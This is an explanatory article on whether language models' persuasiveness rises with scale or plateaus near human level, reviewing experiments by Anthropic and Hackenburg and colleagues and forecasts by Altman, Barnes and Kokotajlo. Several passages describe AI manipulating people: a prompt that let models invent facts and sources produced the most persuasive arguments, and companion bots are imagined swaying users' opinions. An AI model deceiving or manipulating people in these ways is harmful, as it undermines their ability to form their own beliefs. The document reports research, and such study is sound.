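# Whether AI persuasiveness keeps rising with scale or levels off near human level

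## How persuasion is measured, and what levelling off would mean

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. The systems used are mostly large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text in reply to text. They can write a political message or hold a typed conversation and answer a person's objections. Researchers in universities, government institutes and AI companies run experiments on both, usually on opinions about public policy such as immigration, healthcare or taxation.

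Language models may keep getting more persuasive as they become larger or better trained, or their persuasiveness may level off near that of a human persuader. Much of the dispute over which will happen depends on how researchers measure persuasion and what they count as levelling off.

### The standard experiment

Researchers recruit thousands of adults online, often through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. A computer assigns each person at random to a treatment group, which meets an attempt at persuasion, or to a control group, which does not. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement with a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two averages, in percentage points (pp):

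persuasive effect = average rating in the treatment group − average rating in the control group

Suppose the statement is that the government should tax sugary drinks more heavily. If the treatment group averages 58 and the control group 50, the persuasive effect is 8 pp. Everyone could have moved by 8 points, or one person in five could have moved by 40 while the rest did not move, so an effect of 8 pp does not mean that 8 per cent of people changed their minds.

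Random assignment justifies the subtraction. With enough people, the two groups contain nearly the same mix of ages, party loyalties and prior opinions, and the attempt at persuasion is the only systematic difference between them.

A simpler design would drop the control group, ask for opinions before and after the message, and count the whole change as persuasion. Suppose the treatment group averaged 48 beforehand and 58 afterwards, a change of 10 points. If a control group also started at 48 and drifted to 50 without any persuasion, two of those ten points came from something other than the message. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) lists inattention, random noise and biases in how people respond to questions among the possible causes. Selection can also contribute. If researchers recruit only people whose first rating was very low, some of them will have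 answered low by accident, and their second rating will tend to be higher whatever they read in between.

A control group corrects only for influences that affect both groups. People who have just read a one-sided argument may guess what result the researchers hope for and give it to them, and a control group that read nothing would not correct for this. Anthropic's researchers asked people for ratings from 1 to 7 before and after they read an argument of about 250 words. As a control, they showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. This is a reasonable check on careless answering, but a weaker guide to how much opinions on a contested policy change without an argument, because few people doubt such facts to begin with.

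Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, used the simplest kind of control group, one that read no message. The study randomly assigned each of its 25,982 American participants one of ten policy issues, then placed them in an AI group with a probability of 75 per cent, a control group with 20 per cent, or a group that read a human-written message with 5 per cent. People in the AI group read a single static message of about 200 words from one of 24 models. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on 0 to 100 scales. Participants did not rate the issue beforehand, since random assignment made this unnecessary.

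Experiments with live conversation usually ask participants to rate their opinions at the start as well as the end. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults exchanged two to ten turns with a model and answered the same three questions before and after. The effect was still the difference between groups in the final ratings. The starting ratings made the estimate more precise, because much of the spread in final opinions reflects where people began.

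In a hypothetical study with 1,000 people per group and ratings with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval around an effect of 8 pp runs from about 5.4 to 10.6. If adjusting for starting opinions cuts the unexplained standard deviation to 18 points, the interval narrows to about 6.4 to 9.6. Even then, a one-point difference between two models can easily be noise, which is why this research needs such large samples.

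Chatting itself may also have some effect, whatever the content. To account for this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used an active control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Both groups spent time typing to a partner, but only one heard a case for the policy. Effects from experiments with different controls are only roughly comparable.

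### What counts as a bigger model

"Scale" has two common meanings in this literature. One is the number of parameters, the internal numerical settings that training adjusts. The other is the amount of computation that developers spend on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Researchers count this computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. It depends on the size of the model and on the quantity of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For the open models in the 2025 conversation experiments, the figures that Hackenburg and colleagues list follow a simple rule:

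pretraining computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameter count and training computation can rank models differently. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model with 14 billion parameters was trained on 4 trillion, so the smaller model took more than twice as much computation to train. A tenfold increase in parameters can also be a hundredfold increase in computation, if the developer also trains on ten times as many tokens.

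Companies keep the sizes of the leading commercial models secret, so any chart of scale has to estimate them. In the 2024 message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as a cautious lower bound, while unconfirmed reports put both above a trillion. Their conclusions held when they assumed larger sizes, but the uncertainty affects the models that matter most for any claim about levelling off.

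Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves. It may include fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining is usually measured by loss, a number that reflects how well the raw model compresses text and does not depend on post-training. Two models with identical pretraining may therefore behave differently in a conversation.

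Measuring the effect of size alone requires holding post-training constant. The 2024 message experiment used 22 open base models, each fine-tuned on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. The 2025 conversation experiments used open models trained on the same 100,000 sample conversations. This is impossible with commercial models, because outsiders can neither see nor repeat the developer's post-training.

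Comparing old models with new ones does not isolate the effect of size. Anthropic's 2024 study covered three generations of Claude in two size classes, but successive generations differ in far more than size. Those other differences have since grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* that several changes arrived within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and models that write out their reasoning before they reply. A rise in persuasiveness from one year to the next could come from any of these, so AI could keep becoming more persuasive even if larger models were no more persuasive than smaller ones.

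### Three ways for a curve to bend

Because models range from millions of parameters to perhaps trillions, researchers usually plot their size on a logarithmic axis. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 is raised to get it, so the logarithm of 10 is 1, of 100 is 2, and of 1,000 is 3. Every tenfold increase therefore takes up the same width on the axis.

The table gives the persuasive effect of four imaginary models, each ten times the size of the one before, under two assumptions. All the numbers are invented.

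| Parameters (billions) | Logarithm of that number | Log-linear curve (pp) | Saturating curve (pp) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

The log-linear curve, 4 + 2 × log₁₀(billions of parameters), rises 2 pp with every tenfold increase in parameters and would reach 12 pp at 10,000 billion. The saturating curve rises 3 pp with the first tenfold increase, 0.9 pp with the second and 0.1 pp with the third. It approaches a maximum of about 8 pp, so another tenfold increase would add almost nothing.

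Both curves have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of scale adds less than the one before. On the log-linear curve, the rise from 4 to 6 pp takes 9 billion extra parameters and the rise from 8 to 10 pp takes 900 billion, so each extra billion adds on average a hundredth as much in the later stretch. Saturation is a narrower term, because it also implies a maximum.

The difference between the log-linear and saturating curves is hard to see on an ordinary linear axis. If the axis is 20 centimetres wide and runs from 0 to 1,000 billion parameters, the three smaller models all fall within the first 2 centimetres. Over the remaining 18, the log-linear curve rises from 8 to 10 pp and the saturating curve from 7.9 to 8. Both rise steeply at the left edge and then look nearly flat, so a reader could conclude that either had reached a ceiling. Real data have the same problem. In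 the 2024 message experiment, 14 of the 24 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and on a linear axis ending at 300 billion they all fall within the first 2.5 per cent of the width.

A logarithmic axis can mislead in the opposite direction. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* uses the example of a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model, on which accuracy at competition mathematics rises in a straight line as computation increases. Because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the line looks like steady progress even though each further gain takes far more computation than the one before. One writer on persuasion may therefore report a reliable return to scale and another sharply diminishing returns, and both may be correctly describing the same line. Their forecasts differ if they disagree about whether the next tenfold increase will add as much as the last.

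That is hard to establish from a handful of noisy points. At 100 billion parameters the two invented curves are 0.1 pp apart, which no feasible experiment could detect. They differ clearly only at the largest size, where there are few real models and their true scale is often unknown. Researchers can fit several formulas to the same data and see which performs best. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2024 message experiment, compared a log-linear curve with four others, including a power law, which has no maximum, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and has one. One test left out each language model in turn, fitted the curve to the rest, and measured how far off its prediction was for the missing one. Such a test can rank the formulas within the range of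 the data, but it helps less beyond that range, where any ceiling would lie.

The same paper uses natural logarithms, so one unit means multiplying by about 2.7, not 10. A slope of 1 pp per natural-log unit equals about 2.3 pp per tenfold increase, so a reader who mistakes one unit for a tenfold increase will underestimate the effect of size by more than half.

A curve may also flatten because the opinion scale or the audience leaves little room for further change, which researchers call a ceiling effect. This is common elsewhere in AI. Most standard tests saturate within months or years of their introduction, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and a flat score then reflects the limits of the test more than those of the models.

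### Which humans, and in what medium

"Human level" depends on who writes the human arguments, so an AI that matches the human benchmark in one study may not match it in another. Anthropic asked survey participants, who were not experts in persuasion, to write its human arguments, three for each claim, and offered a bonus to the most persuasive author. In their 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used ten messages, one for each issue, that researchers had written and that had already proved persuasive in earlier work.

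The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how wide the choice is. Their human persuaders included:

- a sample of 132 ordinary survey workers;
- 87 survey workers who had come out on top in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants;
- professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them;
- 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition;
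- 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of extra coaching.

Pay and preparation differed too. The ordinary workers earned £12 an hour and got no advance notice, while the debaters helped choose the issues and had paid time to research them. A model could out-persuade the average survey worker and still lose to a well-prepared champion, and either comparison would be a fair test of whether AI has passed human level.

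Reports that a model "matches" humans often mean only that the experiment found no significant difference. An experiment with few human messages or few readers can miss a real gap. In the 2024 experiment, about 1,300 people read a human message, but each issue had only one such message, so a weak one would have lowered the human score for that issue.

There is no obvious reason why AI persuasiveness should stop rising at human level. If models and people proved equally persuasive, the audience might be unwilling to change their views any further for anyone, or the models might still be improving. A single comparison cannot show which is true. Researchers would need to test larger or better-trained models, or more skilled humans, to see whether the effect can go higher.

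The medium can favour either the human or the AI persuader. A person who writes a short message has time to think and revise, and the reader cannot answer back. In a live typed chat, the persuader must respond to whatever the other person writes, and a human is limited by typing speed. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that humans could not borrow text from an AI, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed people who would otherwise have pasted in prepared answers. In speech, video and face-to-face meetings, tone of voice, rapport and the speaker's standing may also affect how persuasive someone is. Knowing the persuader may matter too, since the persuaders and their audience in these experiments were strangers, and a friend or a family doctor starts with trust that a stranger in a chat window lacks.

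## 2020 to 2023: the prediction that superhuman persuasion would come early

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He gave no reasons or dates in the one-sentence post and did not define "superhuman". In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites the post as a sign that worry about persuasive AI reaches the top of the industry.

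Altman's other remarks that year suggest he had one-to-one conversation in mind. At a Senate hearing in May, he named models' ability "to manipulate, to persuade" among his greatest concerns (The Spokesman-Review). In August he wrote that "personalized 1:1 persuasion", combined with high-quality generated media, would be a powerful force (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Sam Altman Fears AI's Effect on Elections*). But two weeks after his prediction, he told a Canadian conference that nobody knew how big an impact personalised persuasion might have (Deschamps, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises concerns about AI's effect on future elections*).

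### Why persuasion might come first

Writers on AI risk had given reasons for such a prediction some years earlier. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, started from the premise that persuasion does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level competence. Campaigns already tested rival versions of a message on small audiences, and recommendation algorithms already chose what people read. These weak persuasion tools could keep improving long before AGI. Even a chatbot that could not hold a good conversation might coach a human persuader by predicting how the other person would react and suggesting what to say.

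Kokotajlo also thought persuasion could improve a lot. Some strategies work only after long refinement on a particular kind of listener, and no human has enough conversations to refine them, but an AI system with records of millions of conversations might. In Kokotajlo's invented example, the system has found that a certain sequence of topics, followed by sympathy and a change of subject, leads half of a demographic group to accept an argument a week later, compared with a tenth otherwise. Language models had also made it easy to measure things like a person's ideology, so developers could train a system to change them, using faster and less noisy feedback than past propagandists had.

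Kokotajlo concluded from this that progress would probably be gradual, that defences would improve too, and that persuasion tools were unlikely to become massively better. Still, he thought that even a message spreading 10 per cent faster, or a request succeeding 30 per cent more often, would be "a big deal". His forecast supports the early arrival of useful persuasion tools, but gives little support for a leap far beyond human ability.

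*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman and explained more fully why persuasion might be easy to train. Reinforcement learning is easier when the reward follows soon after the action. A persuasive chat lasts minutes or hours, and the listener can report an opinion as soon as it ends, while a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. Barnes argued that even if developers waited several days to ask for the listener's opinion, persuasion would be much easier to learn than acting in the world over days to years. The system could also start by imitating skilled human persuaders.

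The feedback would also be cheap. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 5 million hours of chatting with an AI, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. As a rough illustration, suppose opinion ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and two tactics differ in their effect by 1 point. An experiment would need about 14,000 conversations per tactic for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A canvasser who has had 10,000 conversations has too few for even one such comparison, while 30 million would be enough for about 1,000.

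Barnes also guessed that persuading most people may depend largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faked empathy and group loyalty, all of which language models imitate well, and less on long, carefully consistent argument. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that models will have learned to manipulate people by reading novels and Machiavelli (quoted in CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*, 2023). If persuasion instead requires knowledge and sound reasoning, it should improve roughly in step with general ability, and there is less reason to expect it to reach superhuman level before other skills.

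AI might also gain great influence by spending more time with people, even if each hour were no more persuasive than an hour with a charismatic person. Barnes noted that friends and partners probably shape opinions far more than advertisements do, but their time is limited. An AI companion or assistant could spend hours every day with each of its users.

Barnes, unlike Altman, defined what she was forecasting and gave probabilities. She assumed about $100 million of dedicated effort and estimated the chance that each technology would be possible at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over long periods.

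| Capability | What it would do to about half of users | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| Highly competent persuasion | After talking to an AI that they know may be lying, they trust it above other sources for at least the next few days | 15% |
| Companion bot | After some months they are emotionally attached to it, and it sways their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
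| Assistant bot | They rely on its advice over that of friends where they cannot check the facts, and let it filter their information | 30% |

She called the numbers "very made-up", but she thought each of these capabilities would probably not arrive by that deadline, and she gave the most dramatic one about a one-in-seven chance of arriving in time. Altman was considerably more confident, using the word "expect".

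### The sceptics' case

Barnes set out many of the objections herself. Our ancestors probably gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways for a stranger to change someone's mind on an important matter. Deliberate attempts to find such methods, including MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War mind-control programme, had achieved little. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite the campaigning in those years.

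Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, made a similar case about generative AI and false information. They argued that persuasion is difficult and that political advertising has small effects, whether or not campaigns tailor it to the recipient. Messages were already easy to produce, they said, but hard to get in front of people, who have limited attention and mostly get their news from a few mainstream outlets. They also doubted that language models could personalise well, since the models of the time had no direct information about their users.

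This is strong evidence against the idea that a flood of AI-written posts and advertisements would transform public opinion, but it has less bearing on long conversations. Barnes's evolutionary argument concerns short encounters with people we have no reason to trust, so it doesn't cover an assistant that has earned our trust by giving good advice for a year. Simon and colleagues mention chatbots that form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, which is close to what worried Altman, but they set the possibility aside as entirely speculative.

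The sceptics also raised an objection about feedback. A developer can easily ask people what they think just after a chat, but Barnes conceded that their answers are a poor measure of lasting belief. People may say things they do not believe, or change their minds back within a week. A system trained on such answers might become very good at getting people to agree in surveys without getting any better at changing what they do. Follow-up surveys would help, but they cost more and yield less data.

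Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, doubted that AI could master debate in the way it had mastered board games. A chess program can learn from millions of games with an undisputed winner, but a debate often has no clear winner, nobody can score each move objectively, and large collections of structured debates do not exist. A debater also has to be understood by the audience, while a chess program can win with moves that no human understands. Barnes's proposal avoids part of this difficulty, because a change in a listener's rating can serve as a score even when nobody can say who won. The score is noisy, and the sceptics doubted that it captures lasting persuasion.

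### Where the systems stood

Slonim and his colleagues at IBM had built Project Debater, the best-known attempt at a persuasive machine before ChatGPT. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, added general arguments that people had written or edited, matched rebuttals to a transcript of its opponent's speech, and read out the result in a synthetic voice. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a former European champion, on whether to subsidise preschool. Project Debater argued for the subsidies, which 79 per cent of the audience supported before the debate, so it could win over at most 21 per cent, while Natarajan could win over up to 87 per cent. This ceiling effect makes the audience vote a poor test of skill.

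The researchers therefore also ran a more systematic evaluation, in which 15 crowdworkers judged each opening speech on 78 debate topics without being told who or what had written it. Project Debater scored well above every other automatic system, including a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but significantly below expert human debaters. It also made some basic mistakes, such as bringing up livestock when the motion was to increase the use of artificial insemination.

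These results show that experts were still ahead, but are weak evidence about persuasion because the crowdworkers judged whether a speech was good, and the researchers did not measure whether it changed anyone's opinion. Project Debater was also built from many specialised components. Slonim and colleagues assumed that no single model trained from start to finish could readily do the same job, and large language models soon made that assumption look doubtful.

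*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined a much larger body of evidence, 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants, and found AI and humans about equally persuasive overall. AI was worse at changing what people intended to do, but did not differ significantly from humans in its effect on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour.

The average covers technologies as different as chatbots, robot journalists, recommendation systems and AI doctors, according to a summary by CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong. AI affected behaviour more than humans did in one-way communication, but not in two-way communication. The summary suggests that people may see a machine as more accurate and objective, and act on that impression. If so, some of these experiments measured how people respond to the idea of a machine rather than how well it argues. The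 average gave little reason to think that AI was already superhuman at persuasion in 2023, but it could not show how persuasive a large language model would be in conversation.

Researchers were only beginning to test such models. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, later found seven studies that compared language models with people and met their criteria. Three used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models that preceded GPT-4, to write propaganda, pro-vaccination messages and arguments about policy. All three used static messages of fewer than 200 words, so they did not test the interactive persuasion that Altman and Barnes had in mind.

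### What "superhuman persuasion" could mean

People can read Altman's phrase in at least three ways: better than an average person, better than experts at the same task, or able to move almost anyone to almost anything. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published eight weeks after his post, shows how much these differ. The company rated persuasion risk as "medium" if a model could persuade as well as typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. "High" meant matching a "country-wide change agent", which the framework does not define further. "Critical" meant that a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest, and it was the only level the company described as a "superhuman persuasive threat". OpenAI later removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through other means, such as limits on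 political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

The standard experiment can test whether AI is more persuasive than an average person if researchers add a group that hears ordinary people argue for the same position in the same format. The claim would be confirmed if the AI had a clearly larger effect across many issues. To refute it for a given model, an experiment would have to be large enough to rule out any meaningful AI advantage.

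Testing AI against experts requires well-prepared people with several kinds of expertise, since a champion debater may be a poor canvasser. If these people still matched or beat the best models, the claim would be false for now. If the models won, it would be true for that task and medium. The medium in the 2026 contests was typed chat.

Average effects are not enough to show that AI can talk almost anyone into almost anything. Suppose a control group rates a policy at 30 out of 100 on average. A persuader who brought nearly everyone to at least 90 would have an effect of around 60 pp, so an effect of 10 pp would fall far short of that even if it were twice what any human could achieve. Researchers would also have to measure how many people changed strongly held beliefs, whether they did so against their own interests, and how long the changes lasted. Evidence against the claim is easy to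 collect, because a sizeable group that resists the best available persuader is enough to refute it for that persuader. Full confirmation would be hard to obtain ethically, since it would mean talking people into acting against their own interests.

Altman also predicted an order, with superhuman persuasion arriving well before superhuman general intelligence. Checking this requires a date for each and some idea of how long "well before" is. For her own forecasts, Barnes set the gap at a year or more before AI could plan across different fields over months, well enough to automate 90 per cent of a chief executive's job. Altman gave no such standard, and whether he is right may also depend on the meaning of "superhuman". AI could overtake the average person at persuasion years before it reached general intelligence, yet never become able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Nor does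 the order determine whether persuasiveness levels off. It could become superhuman first and then stop improving just above expert level, or it could keep improving and still become superhuman after general intelligence does.

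## 2024: the first measurements across model sizes

In April 2024 Anthropic published a study comparing five versions of its assistant Claude to see how persuasiveness changed as the models improved. Two were smaller, cheaper models (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and three were larger "frontier" models (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus).

The researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. They wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each, 56 in all. Each model argued for the claims under four different prompts. One asked for a case that would convince a sceptic, one for the techniques of an expert persuasive writer, and one for logical reasoning, while the fourth allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Three people read each argument, and a model's score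 was the average change in readers' agreement with the claim, on the 1 to 7 scale, across all its arguments.

In both classes, each newer model scored higher than the one before. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the models. The human-written arguments scored higher than Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. The prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) described the results as a steady and rapid improvement.

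The study was too small to measure the gap between Claude 3 Opus and people precisely. Anthropic recruited 3,832 participants, and *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) counts 3,939 ratings in the data the company released. That is roughly 670 ratings per model and 500 for the human arguments. Most participants either kept their rating the same or raised it by one point, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for either side.

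The study also could not show whether the improvement was slowing down, because it had only two data points for one class of models and three for the other.

### Newer models and larger models

Anthropic described its result as a scaling trend, in which persuasiveness rises "as models get larger and more capable". But the study mostly compared newer models with older ones, and a newer model is not necessarily larger.

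Soon afterwards the leading models shrank. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from prices and response speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. The estimates are rough, and the one for GPT-4o could be off by a factor of two. Open models with 70 and 123 billion parameters, whose sizes are public, did better on standard benchmarks than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Erdil attributes the shift partly to developers training smaller models on more text, and partly to distillation, in which a small model learns to match the performance of a large one.

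Training after pretraining can also raise ability, even when pretraining hardly changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A similar difference between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus could have produced Anthropic's trend even if the two models were the same size.

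Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus come closest to a fair comparison of size because they belong to the same generation. Opus, the larger model, was more persuasive. But this is only one pair, and outsiders do not know how large either model is or how much their training differed.

### Twenty-four models and 720 messages

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of size. They collected data between 9 April and 17 May 2024, released a preprint in June and published the journal version in March 2025. They tested 22 open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon). Models within a family mostly share a similar design and similar training text, so comparisons within families come close to comparing size alone. The main result held after they adjusted for differences between families. They also tested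 GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as the leading commercial models of the time.

A base model has only been pretrained, so it continues whatever text it receives and often fails to follow instructions. The shared fine-tuning on 10,000 examples was meant to correct this, not to teach persuasion. In a pilot with 2,325 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three different collections of such examples and compared the results with Meta's own instruction-tuned version. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness among the four models. This supports the choice of training data for small models, but it is weaker evidence that 10,000 examples bring out everything a model ten times larger can do.

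Each of the 24 models then wrote three messages on each of ten issues, using slightly different prompts, for 720 in total. The positions included abolishing the electoral college, restoring the vote to convicted felons and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. All ten issues came from earlier research, which had shown that people could be persuaded on them and that average opinion among both Democrats and Republicans was moderate enough to move in either direction. The results are therefore unlikely to be explained by a ceiling effect from people who already agreed completely.

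About 2,400 people read messages from each of the four largest models, but only about 350 read messages from each of the 14 smallest, because the random assignment divided the AI group equally between four size classes before choosing a model.

### What the slope amounts to

Hackenburg and colleagues first estimated the persuasive effect of each message against the control group, then related those effects to the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count. On average, the effect was 1.26 percentage points larger for each one-unit increase in the logarithm (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.87), though the slope varied between issues.

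To find the predicted difference between two models, multiply the slope by the natural logarithm of the ratio of their sizes:

difference in persuasive effect = 1.26 × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size)

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69 and that of 10 is about 2.30, which gives the following gains.

| Increase in parameters | Predicted gain (pp) | 95% interval (pp) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doubling | 0.87 | 0.45 to 1.30 |
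| Tenfold | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Hundredfold | 5.8 | 3.0 to 8.6 |

Because the curve is log-linear, going from 300 to 600 billion parameters adds no more than going from 7 to 14 billion.

The table gives only differences, because it is unclear which model size the average effect applies to. The paper reports an average effect of 5.77 pp for a model of average size, which it gives as 37.9 billion parameters, the arithmetic mean of the 24 sizes. But the analysis used the logarithm of model size, and the mean logarithm corresponds to only about 6 billion parameters. Choosing one size over the other shifts the whole line by more than 2 pp but doesn't change its slope.

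Hackenburg and colleagues concluded in the preprint that the leading models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The slope hardly justifies "barely", since 2.9 pp is half of the average effect. The direct comparisons support the word better, since neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. No model significantly outperformed the human-written messages.

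If the two commercial models have 300 billion parameters, as the researchers assumed, the line predicts that they should beat a 7-billion-parameter model by about 4.7 pp. Qwen1.5-7B came closer than that, perhaps because it was unusually persuasive for its size or because the commercial models were less persuasive than the line predicts. Chance could also explain part of the discrepancy. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a comparison between a model with 350 readers and one with 2,400 has a margin of error of about 3.4 pp, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of 2 or 3 pp. The slope is the better guide to the general effect of size because it draws on all 24 models, but the comparison with Qwen1.5-7B shows that a small model can come close to the best.

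### Task completion and the predicted ceiling

Beyond reporting diminishing returns, the researchers predicted in the preprint an "imminent ceiling" on how much more persuasive larger models could become with static messages. Their log-linear curve cannot support this prediction by itself, because it has no maximum. They also tested for a departure from the log-linear trend by adding squared and cubed terms, but these did not significantly improve the fit. Their case for a ceiling therefore depends on their explanation of why larger models were more persuasive.

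They looked for features of the messages that might account for it, including length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral and emotional language. They also gave each message one point for each of three basic requirements:

- it mostly used correct spelling, punctuation and grammar;
- it was mostly about the assigned issue;
- it mostly argued for the assigned side.

The total, from 0 to 3, was the message's task-completion score. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8 per cent of their judgements. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96 per cent of the time, so they used it to score the full set.

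Task completion was the only feature that significantly predicted persuasiveness. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, while persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the score, which amounts to comparing models that completed the task equally well, the effect of size on persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

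GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance. If size makes a model more persuasive only by making its messages more coherent and relevant, then even larger models would be no more persuasive than these two.

The analysis probably explains much of the difference at the lower end. A model with 70 million parameters often produces incoherent or off-topic text, which is unlikely to change opinions about foreign aid. Learning to write a relevant paragraph is a large improvement, but further scaling can't repeat it.

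It is much less convincing about the upper end, because the score doesn't measure any quality beyond being coherent and on topic. A dull but relevant paragraph gets the same 3 points as an excellent one. The leading models' perfect scores are therefore a ceiling effect in the measure. They show that these models no longer make elementary mistakes, but not whether a larger model might choose better evidence or anticipate more of the reader's objections. Anthropic's results give some reason to think that such differences matter, since Claude 3 Opus was more persuasive than Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, which could presumably also write a coherent argument on an assigned topic.

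The statistical adjustment also has weaknesses. The researchers had not preregistered it, meaning they had not committed to it before seeing the data. Size and task completion rise together, so 24 models are not many for separating their effects. An effect that is no longer significant may also still be above zero. The score could also stand in for another, unmeasured ability that larger models have. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed the experiment for this purpose and wrote that the inference "should be held lightly". A stronger test would compare many models that all complete the task perfectly but differ widely in size.

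### Other curves and the journal version

The journal version compared five curves, which added a second argument for a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted the curves to participants' individual ratings. They scored each curve on its error in predicting a language model left out of the fitting, and on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra complexity. Lower is better on both measures.

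| Curve | Has a maximum | AIC above the best | Prediction error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | No | 9.4 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 11.3 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 95.4 | 3.17 |

A log-logistic curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis. It is nearly flat for tiny models, rises for mid-sized ones and flattens again towards a maximum. Some statisticians would regard an AIC difference of 9.4 as substantial, but the four best curves have similar prediction errors. Under a related criterion that penalises complexity more heavily, the log-logistic curve is only 1.5 ahead of the log-linear one.

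The choice of curve matters much more for forecasts than for the existing data. Under the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 pp more persuasive than the 300 billion model. Under the preregistered slope, those gains would be 2.9 and 5.8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated that a power law would allow a gain of perhaps 5 pp, and they note that the difference between 1 and 5 pp can be highly consequential in politics.

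An S-shaped curve can also fit the data better than a straight line because of the smallest models. If they are all equally unpersuasive, a curve that starts out flat will fit them better, whatever the largest models do. The good fit at the lower end would then make the predicted flattening at the upper end seem better supported than it is. Since the smallest models were also the most likely to fail the task, the curve fitting and the task-completion analysis may partly reflect the same weakness in those models.

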